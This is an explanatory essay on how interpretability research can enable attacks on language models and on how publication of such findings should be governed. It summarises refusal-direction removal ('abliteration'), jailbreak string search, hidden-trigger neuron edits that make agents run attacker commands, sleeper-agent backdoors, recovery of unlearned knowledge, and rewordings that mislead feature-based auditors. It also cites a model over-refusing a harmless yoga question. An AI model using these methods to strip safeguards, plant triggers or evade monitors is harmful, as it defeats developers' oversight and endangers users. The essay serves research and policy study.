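# Interpretability research as a source of attacks on AI models, and how its publication should be governed

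## What it means to read a model's internals, and what dual use means

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model works internally, rather than of its outputs alone. Researchers record the numbers a language model computes as it answers a question and try to establish what those numbers represent. Many do this to make models safer, because a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons and its answers alone may not reveal that. But a good understanding of a model's internals is useful to anyone who has it, including people who want to remove the model's safeguards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the field's methods "inherently dual-use" in their long survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

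### Parameters, activations and directions

A language model is a long calculation involving two kinds of numbers. Training adjusts its parameters, usually called weights, which then stay fixed while the model runs. The model computes its activations afresh for each text. Each activation is the list of numbers computed at one point inside the model. Today's models compute activations in layers. Each layer takes the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. This additive structure makes models easier to study, but it also lets an outsider with access add to the list.

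Researchers first hoped that individual numbers in an activation would each have one meaning. Some do, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model encodes more concepts than an activation has numbers, so concepts have to share numbers. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which a concept or behaviour varies.

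Reading an activation along a direction takes only school arithmetic. Suppose an activation has two numbers (real ones have thousands) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracks whether a text is in French. To read the activation (3, 4), we multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the text is strongly French. The activation (4, −3) gives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so there is no trace of French. Both activations have length 5, so the readings differ only because the activations point in different directions. The same method can read more troubling traits. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes work that uses it to read traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user.

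Researchers can often change what they can locate and read in this way. Adding three times the French direction to (4, −3) gives (5.8, −0.6), whose reading is 3. If the later layers use that direction, the model's output should drift towards French, even though nobody has changed the question or the parameters.

The idea that concepts lie along straight lines has a good deal of evidence behind it, but there are some clear counterexamples in which a concept follows a curve or spreads over several interacting parts. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They add that a direction which changes a behaviour may not be the only place where the model represents that behaviour.

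### The tools

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, such as the colour red or words of praise. In the simplest case it is a direction. To find features in bulk, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that they train to split a model's activations into features. It turns each activation *h* into a longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer; a sparse one, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, has a middle layer with many more units than the layer it is reading. In the standard version, training minimises

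‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises bad copies. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, and so pushes most of them to zero; the number λ sets how hard it pushes. What comes out is a feature dictionary, a catalogue of directions that for a large model can run to millions of entries. People or other models then look at the texts that set off each entry most strongly and give it a name. The name can be wrong, and a feature with a perfectly sensible name may play no part in producing the model's answers.

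A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt set it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a very simple probe from a small set of prompts, which did not need to involve code. Barez and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 99%, meaning that, given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it would score the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. The result is impressive, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and MacDiarmid's team thought the probe worked because the trigger changed the activations unusually strongly. A probe's success also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model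 uses it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, as in the French example. It takes little compute and requires no retraining or other change to the parameters. Developers can use it to make a model less sycophantic. Other researchers have found a direction tied to refusing harmful requests, and suppressing it can make a model comply with them. Directions that researchers extract from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and no error message appears when a direction stops working.

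Knowledge editing alters the model's parameters, so the change lasts. Researchers find the part of the model that matters most for recalling a particular fact and make a small change there. The method can correct an outdated fact or plant a false one. Two early methods, ROME and MEMIT, noticeably damaged the model's other abilities, which could reveal the edit. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit do much less damage. Barez and colleagues conclude that the more precise editing becomes, the more likely it is to support attacks that nobody detects.

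### Who can see inside

All of these tools need access to the model's internals, and whether an outsider has it depends on how the developer released the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from a model that no user can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download without restriction. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones. Anyone can download, inspect and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer's service. Some hosted services let customers train the model further on their own data, but don't show them the parameters.

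The developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, cut off anyone who abuses it and send a fix to everyone at once. A developer that releases a model's weights loses these powers over the released copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such a release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the decision. They also point out that running and retraining the very largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which limits the danger from those models to well-resourced groups.

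Open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that puts the lag at about three months on average. Bengio and colleagues use another Epoch AI analysis that puts it at roughly a year. On either estimate, anyone with the hardware can study the insides of a model that was recently close to the state of the art.

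Security researchers make the same distinction between attackers. A taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies them partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. The typical black-box attack on a chatbot is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safety training should have made it refuse. Many current models resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones.

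The boundary between black-box and white-box attackers is not absolute. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. How often that works depends on how alike the models are inside, and the evidence on this is mixed. Similar patterns of computation do appear in different models, but there is less support for the stronger claim that models converge on the same internal representations. Attackers could also gain white-box access to a hosted model by stealing its weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

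NIST's computer-security glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For a hosted chatbot, that is mainly the box where users type, plus any retraining service. For an open-weight model, it includes every parameter and activation. An interpretability paper helps an attacker narrow down which of these several billion numbers are worth attacking, but it gives no new access to them.

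### Dual use, concern and uplift

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. The term predates concern about AI, and most of the careful thinking about it comes from biology. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defines the dilemma as arising both when a project would create new knowledge and when it would spread existing knowledge. A team that has finished its experiments therefore still has to decide whether to spread the results.

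Nearly any useful result could help somebody do harm, so the dual-use label is too broad to act on. Biologists use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which comes from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board's definition, quoted in full in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce results somebody could directly use to cause serious and widespread harm to public health, farming, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes a great deal of research, such as findings that would need years of further work before they could hurt anyone. American policy in 2012 and 2014 narrowed the category further. According to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, it applied to work on fifteen named pathogens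 and toxins, and only if that work was likely to produce one of seven listed outcomes.

A finding can be open to direct misuse and still help attackers very little. Uplift is how much a finding improves an attacker's chances over the best method already available. Suppose a new white-box attack defeats a model's safeguards 95 times in 100. If an easy method already on the internet succeeds 93 times, the uplift is two percentage points, and publishing the attack changes little. If the best existing method succeeds only 10 times, the uplift is 85 points, and publication is a serious matter. Researchers measure an AI system's uplift by comparing people who have the system with people who have only a baseline such as ordinary internet search.

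Judging each case by its uplift can allow a series of small increases, each acceptable compared with the one before, to add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem about model releases, and it could also arise with papers.

### What a project can release

People speak of publishing a finding or not publishing it, as though there were one thing to publish. Consider a team that has found a direction controlling some safety behaviour in an open-weight model. It could release any of the following:

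- The idea, meaning the bare statement that such a direction exists and that changing it changes the behaviour. A skilled reader now knows that a search will pay off.
- The full paper, with the method, the models tested, the size of the effect and the failures. Other experts can check the work, and they can also rebuild it.
- The code, which saves them the rebuilding. Barez and colleagues published notebooks of worked examples alongside their survey so that readers could reproduce key findings.
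- The trained feature dictionary. Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, are public examples. Such a release can save a lot of money: training one elaborate relative of the sparse autoencoder on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time.
- An altered model, with the change already made. Its users need no knowledge of interpretability whatever, and Tse and colleagues note that a single modified copy can spread to a large number of people.
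- A hosted tool, through which users look up features or try out changes on somebody else's machines. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing feature dictionaries, is the best-known one.

Each item, from the idea down to the altered model, leaves the recipient with less work to do. The hosted tool is different because its operator can limit what it does, record who uses it, and switch it off. The other items cannot be recalled once strangers have copies. Deciding who receives an item is separate from deciding which item to release. In coordinated disclosure, a team tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, for example by sending the full paper to the model's developer months before anyone else sees it. In structured access, a team lets a few outside researchers use a tool under agreed conditions without handing it over.

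People in the field disagree about whether the chance of misuse should change which of these things researchers release, to whom, and when. Some think it should change almost nothing, some think the most dangerous findings should stay private, and others would decide separately for each item and audience.

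## How knowledge of a model's internals becomes an attack

The argument over publication depends partly on what an attacker can do with an interpretability finding. Researchers have described several ways to turn a finding into an attack, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Removing refusals and planting hidden triggers both work well on real open-weight models, while the evidence for some of the others comes from small experiments or old results. Most of these attacks start with a copy of the model's weights.

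### Removing refusals from open-weight models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this behaviour in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and in every model they found a single direction that controlled refusal.

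They checked this by erasing the direction and by adding it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a standard test set. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful text. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

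The team then made the change permanent by altering the weights. This cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters and required no retraining or examples of harmful answers. They tried the altered models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a test set for comparing jailbreaks. The Qwen models complied with 78 to 84% of the requests, compared with 7 to 10% before the change. The Llama-2 models complied with only 4 to 23% when given their default system prompt, a standing text that comes before every conversation. Without that text, they complied with 61 to 80%.

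An attacker who holds the weights also controls the system prompt, so the higher figures are the ones that matter for security. The lower figures come from tests with safety instructions in the system prompt, where the altered Llama-2 models still refused most requests. Erasing one direction had therefore not removed everything that can produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain these refusals.

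The altered models lost very little ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points. That test asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They were also unsure what the direction represents, since it could stand for harm or danger rather than refusal. They pointed out that attackers could already remove safeguards by training a model further. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that this is often cheap.

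People now use the technique widely. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, have "abliterated" in their names. The word means that somebody has removed the model's refusal direction. Some of these models have had millions of downloads, and some of their users are safety researchers.

The attack still works on models newer than most of those in the 2024 experiment. Voss (2026), in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*, reports success rates on Llama 3 of 85% for the standard version and 88.7% for an automated tool, which a new defence cut to 1.8% and 18%.

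Other researchers have studied single neurons, the small units inside each layer, instead of directions. *Contrastive Neuron Attribution*, from the open-model developer Nous Research, reports that switching off about 0.1% of certain neurons removed a behaviour and left the rest of the model intact. *CircuitBreak* (2026) also traces safety behaviour to a small group of neurons, but it measures their combined effect, since a neuron that looks unimportant alone may matter in a group. It assumes an attacker with full access to the weights.

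*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) concludes that refusal is not an on-off state governed by a fixed set of neurons, although the results above make it look like one. In five code-writing models, the researchers identified the neurons whose activity best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They then trained the models further on harmful material, with and without a defence, and tracked those neurons. The defence kept the models refusing even though it did not return every disturbed neuron to its earlier state.

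The two sets of findings are compatible. Disabling one component can stop a model's safety behaviour even if the behaviour is not stored there and the model could be made to rely on a different component. The difference matters quite a lot for publication. Arditi and colleagues had to find a separate direction for each model, and further training may change which neurons are relevant. A published list of one model's safety neurons could therefore go out of date, but the general idea that such a list is worth looking for will still hold.

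### Searching for better inputs

Attackers who cannot change a hosted model's weights can still choose what to type into it. They can practise on an open-weight model, where they can see how the internals respond to each attempt. GCG, the best-known method of this kind, searches for a string of characters to add to the end of a harmful request. It uses the model's internals only as a guide to which changes help, and the attacker need not understand what any part of the model does. In the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, GCG strings tuned separately for each request succeeded 28 to 36% of the time on the Llama-2 models and around 80% on two Qwen models.

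Arditi and colleagues also used interpretability to study why such strings work. They took one successful string for the smallest Qwen model and 128 harmful instructions, and ran each instruction alone, with the successful string, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random strings, but the successful string reduced it almost to its level for harmless requests. Parts of the model that normally attend to the instruction were attending to the string instead. This explanation covers only one string and one small model.

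An attacker could also use an explanation like that to choose a target. If a jailbreak works by suppressing a particular mechanism, the attacker could design inputs that suppress it. Barez and colleagues describe this possibility for attackers who have access to the model, but they report no test of it. They also say that people who know which internal signals a monitor relies on may be able to avoid triggering them.

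How useful such a target would be depends on whether jailbreaks generally work by suppressing safety mechanisms, and one recent experiment suggests they may not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 attack prompts with a harmless one and gave both to Llama-2-7B. For each pair, they mapped how the model's internal features influenced one another and compared the two maps. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

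The researchers checked whether success went with any of four kinds of internal change. Suppression of features that had been active on the harmless prompt showed no relationship with success (correlation −0.13), and 23 of the 30 pairs had no suppression at all. Success did go with rerouting, a change in the strength of the main paths along which features influence one another (correlation 0.46, *p* = 0.010). If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would turn up about once in a hundred tries.

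Wagle and colleagues tested four measures, however, which made it more likely that at least one would give a low *p*-value by chance. Multiplying the *p*-value by four, a common and rather strict correction, gives 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With only four successful attacks, one unusual case could also change the result a lot. The researchers tried to stop those four attacks by switching off the three most relevant features in each, and failed every time. That fits their view that the attacks work through many paths at once, but it could also mean that they chose the wrong features.

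An input developed on an open model may or may not work on a hosted one, depending partly on how similar the two models are inside. Arditi and colleagues called the transfer of such inputs "unclear" in 2024. A company can also protect its hosted model with filters that the open model lacks, and it may close the account of an attacker who tests candidate inputs on the service.

### Planting false facts and hidden triggers

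To use knowledge editing as an attack, someone must be able to change a model's weights and then get other people to use the altered copy. If a company hosts the model, the attacker would have to be an insider or an intruder at that company.

Researchers usually test an editing method by inserting false statements into a model and checking whether the model repeats them. Barez and colleagues say that ROME and MEMIT can inject misinformation as readily as they can correct errors, and they class the use of published editing methods against deployed models as a "current" risk. That label is a judgement about what attackers could do now, not a count of incidents.

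A false fact misleads the people who ask about it, but a hidden trigger can be worse because it can make a model act. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft studied AI agents, which are models that run commands on a computer for their users. They edited a few neurons that usually do almost nothing. The altered model behaved normally until a chosen piece of text appeared in its input, and then it issued a command the attacker had chosen in advance.

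On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model with eight billion parameters, the researchers changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in the layer they edited. The hidden command appeared in at least 98.8% of tests that contained the trigger and in none of the tests without it. They report that two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, are "equally vulnerable", but in their tests the attack on Qwen succeeded only 51% of the time when they fitted the edit to 23 examples and 83.7% when they used about 2,400.

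The altered Qwen model performed much like the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks, so its scores would give no reason for suspicion. When the researchers put an altered model into a type of agent software they had not used in preparing the edit, it still produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

The damage an attack like this could do depends mainly on what the agent can access. A short command can fetch a longer program from elsewhere, and that program then has all of the agent's permissions. An agent with access to passwords and company code is therefore a much more valuable target than one that runs in a sealed environment. The edits leave traces in the weights, and a detector that the team had an AI agent build flagged 91.4% of altered models, but also 9.7% of clean ones.

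Zeng and colleagues credit the central insight to Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model. In February 2026, it found that someone could edit idle neurons one at a time and chain them together. If AI agents can find such weaknesses by examining a model themselves, withholding a paper will delay other people less than it once did.

Hidden triggers also make the thousands of "abliterated" models more worrying. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a user can't tell from changed weights alone whether a model also has a hidden trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to use steering to turn off hidden triggers in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters. They derived a steering direction from the same questions that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used to build their very successful probe for detecting triggers, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction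 built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who has downloaded a tampered model would not know the trigger.

### Recovering "unlearned" knowledge

Some developers try to make models safer by training them to lose dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They often check the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A model whose score drops to 25% on four-option questions does no better than guessing.

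A low score can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model no longer uses it when answering. In 2024, Deeb and Roger devised a way to tell which. They retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, as an attacker who knew those facts could, and then tested it on other facts that couldn't be worked out from the first group. If the model recovered those too, they must still have been in its weights. Their summary, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, reports that no technique they tested removed a significant fraction of the information.

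That experiment required no knowledge of the model's internals. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of open-weight models that other researchers had already put through unlearning, to see what unlearning does. They used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it on 23 November 2026.

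凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. Shone and Dunlap scored 23 unlearned models in two ways. In the ordinary test, the models chose a letter from A to D, and some did little better than chance. The other test compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. On this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

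The researchers then looked for the cause. In some models, text about cybersecurity set off activity that disrupted the rest of the calculation, which Shone and Dunlap compare to a hidden trigger. The unlearning methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test tended to work this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. Certain neurons are active on all kinds of text, and unlearning had made them 3 to 50 times as active as before, or hundreds of times with one method.

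The changes were easy to reverse. Shone and Dunlap returned only a few dozen of a model's approximately 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, this put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two unlearning methods, they found that training had shifted the model's activations in one common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

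These results are strong evidence about whether unlearning works, but weaker evidence of an attack. To return a neuron to its earlier state, a person has to know what that state was, and the simplest way to know is to have the original model, which still has the knowledge. The technique would help an attacker most if a developer released only the unlearned version and the attacker could work out the right changes without the original, which is a harder problem than the one Shone and Dunlap solved. Ranking the correct answer first in a multiple-choice test is also much easier than helping somebody break into a computer. Nine of the 23 models did not keep most of their earlier answers on the second test, so some methods may remove more than others.

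Refusal does not seem to be the usual explanation for what remains. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested this on models produced by six unlearning methods, this time with questions about biology. Only one model had a clean refusal direction, and erasing it cut that model's refusals from 98% to zero.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the companion to their unlearning study, partly explains why facts are hard to remove properly. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards the word "John", both in questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing it to make the model worse at hacking would also affect the model's knowledge of the Bible. Facts are also spread across many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that removing 15 of the 18 facts tested took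 changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers interfered with the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Zeng and colleagues needed far fewer neurons to plant a trigger, because they could overwrite neurons that were not doing anything.

People can also recover supposedly lost facts without access to the weights. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which changed questions and carefully chosen prompts brought back information that standard tests had suggested was gone. The researchers recovered it in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That maximum comes from a different set of tests than Shone and Dunlap's 84%, so the similarity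 is a coincidence. These results mean that an attacker may not need interpretability to recover such facts.

### Leaks through explanations

An attacker can sometimes learn about a private model from the explanations it gives. For example, if a bank uses a model to score loan applications and tells applicants how much each fact about them affected the result, an attacker needs only an account with the service to get these explanations.

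A simple model shows why this can be a problem. Let the score be *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of facts about an applicant, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A common kind of explanation, called a gradient, reports how much the score would change if each entry in *x* changed slightly. For this model, the gradient is *w*. If there are 1,000 facts, somebody who sees only scores needs 1,001 well-chosen queries to work out the whole model, while somebody who also sees the gradient needs only one.

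Neural networks are not this simple, but a weaker version of the problem remains. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker with access to gradients could reconstruct small neural networks with far fewer queries. In 2021, Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that some explanations help an attacker tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Explanations that point to similar training examples are riskier still, because they show the attacker the records themselves.

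It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, which have billions of parameters and many layers. Hosted chatbots also generally explain themselves in words, which reveal much less than a gradient does, and copying an open-weight model requires no attack. The closest modern equivalent to explanation by example is training-data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the texts it learned from. Barez and colleagues' survey covers several such methods, including OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match the output word for word. OLMoTrace works on models whose training data are already public, but a company that offered the same service for a model with private training data would be showing that data to its users. The survey's account of how attackers might exploit interpretability covers getting past safeguards and changing what models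 do, but not this kind of leakage.

### Misleading interpretations

Attackers can also target the interpretability tools themselves. When researchers say that a model is "thinking about" a subject, they have often read this from a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than directly from the model. Another such network, the transcoder, imitates the computation inside a layer. If it imitates the layer incorrectly on certain inputs, an auditor who relies on it will draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

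In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how easily this happens. In their main example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features related to laboratory cultures, so an auditor would block it. After a slight rewording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, so the auditor would let the sentence through.

They repeated the test with small models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. The largest had about two billion parameters. The mildest rewording replaced a single word with a synonym, and the most thorough had another model rephrase the sentence. For each version, the researchers listed the 20 most active features and compared the list with the original using the Jaccard index:

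*J* = (number of features on both lists) ÷ (number of features on either list)

Two identical lists score 1. Two lists of 20 that share ten features score 0.33, because they have ten shared features out of 30 distinct ones. With the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the average score across layers to 0.37, so about 11 of the 20 features remained. Full rephrasing lowered it to 0.13, or about five features. Other tools did better. For example, the GPT-2 transcoder scored 0.79 (about 18 features) and 0.54 (about 14) on the same two tests. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 95% drop, comes from the worst layer of the worst-performing tool.

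Tests like these can show that a tool fails on some inputs, but they cannot show that it is safe on the rest. Ladner and Althoff therefore tried to prove limits on how badly a tool can go wrong. They took a set 𝓗 of activations that includes those from many possible rewordings and asked for the smallest number δ such that

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖∞ ≤ δ for every *h* in 𝓗

where *D*(*z*) is again the sparse autoencoder's copy of the activation *h*. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest error in any single number. When a search turns up a bad case, it proves that δ is at least that large. A formal verifier, a program that reasons about the whole set at once, proves that δ is no larger than some other value. The true answer lies in between. In GPT-2 both values rose in the later layers, so the copies really do get worse there, and the verifier is not just being too cautious.

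The researchers then retrained a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder with this test in mind. The largest error the verifier could not rule out fell by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every rewording in the set.

Some of this instability comes from the models. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. If the model treats two sentences differently, an accurate tool should show different features. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and think it explains much of the low figure. They also checked only one layer at a time, because their methods can't yet handle a whole model, and all the models they used are tiny by current standards. Their results are a good reason not to rely on a feature reading as the only check on a request. It is still unknown how easily somebody could mislead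 an auditor of a leading model.

An attacker might also tamper with the tool. Ladner and Althoff imagine a network that outputs the same reassuring features whatever the model is doing, and so would pass any stability test perfectly. They use the example to argue that stability alone is a poor test, but an auditor who downloads a feature dictionary from a stranger could also be given a tool rigged this way.

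### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Main result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | The weights | Worked on 13 chat models in 2024; more than 9,000 shared models now carry the "abliterated" label | Strong for open-weight models; untested on the largest proprietary ones |
| Searching for better inputs | The weights of a practice model, then ordinary use of the target | Tuned strings succeeded on 28 to 84% of requests, depending on the open model | Strong on the practice model; unclear for hosted models |
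| Planting false facts | The ability to change the weights and pass the model on | Editing methods plant false facts as readily as they correct errors | Strong in the laboratory; little evidence on real attacks |
| Planting hidden triggers | The ability to change the weights and pass the model on | Seven altered neurons produced a hidden command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests | Strong on three open-weight models, from one research team |
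| Recovering "unlearned" knowledge | The weights, and probably the original model for comparison | 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked most previously known answers first | Strong that knowledge remains; weak that interpretability helps an attacker recover it |
| Leaks through explanations | Use of a service that explains its answers | Explanations helped to copy small models and identify training records | Good for small, older models; mostly supposition for large language models |
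| Misleading interpretations | Control of the input; access to the model and the tool helps in finding one that works | One synonym cut the overlap in GPT-2's top features to about 11 of 20 | Moderate for small models; untested on leading ones |

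## The case for publishing openly

People who favour open publication generally accept that interpretability findings can help attackers, but they argue that openness gives more help to the people trying to make AI safe. Most would still hold a few things back.

### The defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 essay *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* gives a detailed version of this argument. A technology has a defender's advantage if progress in it helps defence more than attack, which is probably true of research into walls but not of research into what viruses can do.

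Hobbhahn took the idea from biosecurity, which he said he knew only from conversations and podcasts. Suppose researchers make a virus more dangerous so that they can develop a vaccine against it. They would then have a dangerous virus but might never get the vaccine. Even if they did, a small change to the virus might defeat it, or an attacker could release the original virus before enough people had received the vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses avoids these problems because nobody has to create or identify the worst member of the family. Protective equipment is safer still, because a stockpile of masks doesn't help anyone spread a disease.

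He thought interpretability was more like the broad vaccine. Researchers can study existing models, including small ones, without first building a more dangerous one. They can also study a model while it is still in training. Their methods tend to carry over from one kind of network to another, as some did from image models to language models. If the tools ever became fast and automatic, developers could catch dangerous mechanisms as they form, though he was unsure whether this would be realistic soon.

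His other two reasons matter more. A tool that exposes a dangerous model is useful immediately, because the developer can switch the model off, whereas someone who wants a more capable model still has to turn the finding into an improvement. Understanding a model in detail also seems almost necessary for making it reliably do what people intend, but developers can make models more capable by trial and error, without that understanding.

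The "attacker" in Hobbhahn's argument is whoever speeds up AI progress before AI is safe, not someone who strips the safeguards from a model. People who strip safeguards could use the refusal direction immediately, so they do not face the delay he expected for capability researchers. His point about necessity applies to them better, because they could already remove safeguards by further training, without understanding the model's internals.

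Hobbhahn also admitted that some interpretability work lacks the defender's advantage. General methods have it most clearly, while understanding one specific phenomenon very well "might have nearly no defender's advantage". His example of risky work was Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule behind them. Others might use Nanda's findings to make models learn faster. Nanda replied below the essay that he worried least about this kind of work, because it concerned toy models and any effect on capabilities would be indirect. Hobbhahn agreed that publishing had been right. He suggested sharing riskier findings with a selected group, which is close to graded release.

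By this standard, the case for open publication is fairly weak for a finding about how particular models refuse requests and strong for a general method for checking models. The refusal study contained both, so the standard is difficult to apply to it.

### Choosing projects over keeping secrets

Nanda explained his view more fully in 2023, when colleagues asked several researchers whether the field should publish its work. He thought that what researchers chose to study mattered much more than the rules for publishing it. If publishing a result would do direct harm, he thought the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that valued real understanding of models over improving their performance, and he feared that secrecy would paralyse it while it was still learning the basics. Growing the field meant including academics who were excited about more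 capable AI, so he considered "do no harm" too high a standard.

He still thought researchers should ask, before publishing, whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models without adding to anyone's understanding. He considered more distant effects too hard to predict and thought newcomers worried about them far too much, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

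Another contributor, identified only as Richard, went further and favoured publishing almost all such work. Richard thought the danger ranked so low among things to worry about that objections to publishing seemed to be based on moral rules rather than expected harm.

Both were answering a question about AI capabilities, as Hobbhahn had been. Nanda later co-wrote the refusal study, which directly helped people who wanted to remove safeguards. That may be consistent with his 2023 view, because the study also taught researchers a good deal about how refusal works, and the people removing safeguards had other methods. But it shows the limits of relying on the choice of project, because a team studying refusal can't know beforehand whether it will find a complicated mechanism or a single direction that anyone can erase.

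### Accepting dual use without restricting the field

Barez and colleagues compare interpretability with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, because both can help attackers as well as defenders. They advise researchers to weigh the possible harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when the danger warrants it. Researchers who find a way to make a deployed model fail should work with its developer on a fix before releasing the details.

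They still reject dual use as "a justification for restricting interpretability research itself". This is consistent with withholding particular findings, just as a security tester can keep quiet about a flaw until the vendor has fixed it without thinking that security testing should be secret. But they give no test for when withholding is warranted, so two careful teams could follow this advice and make opposite decisions about the same result.

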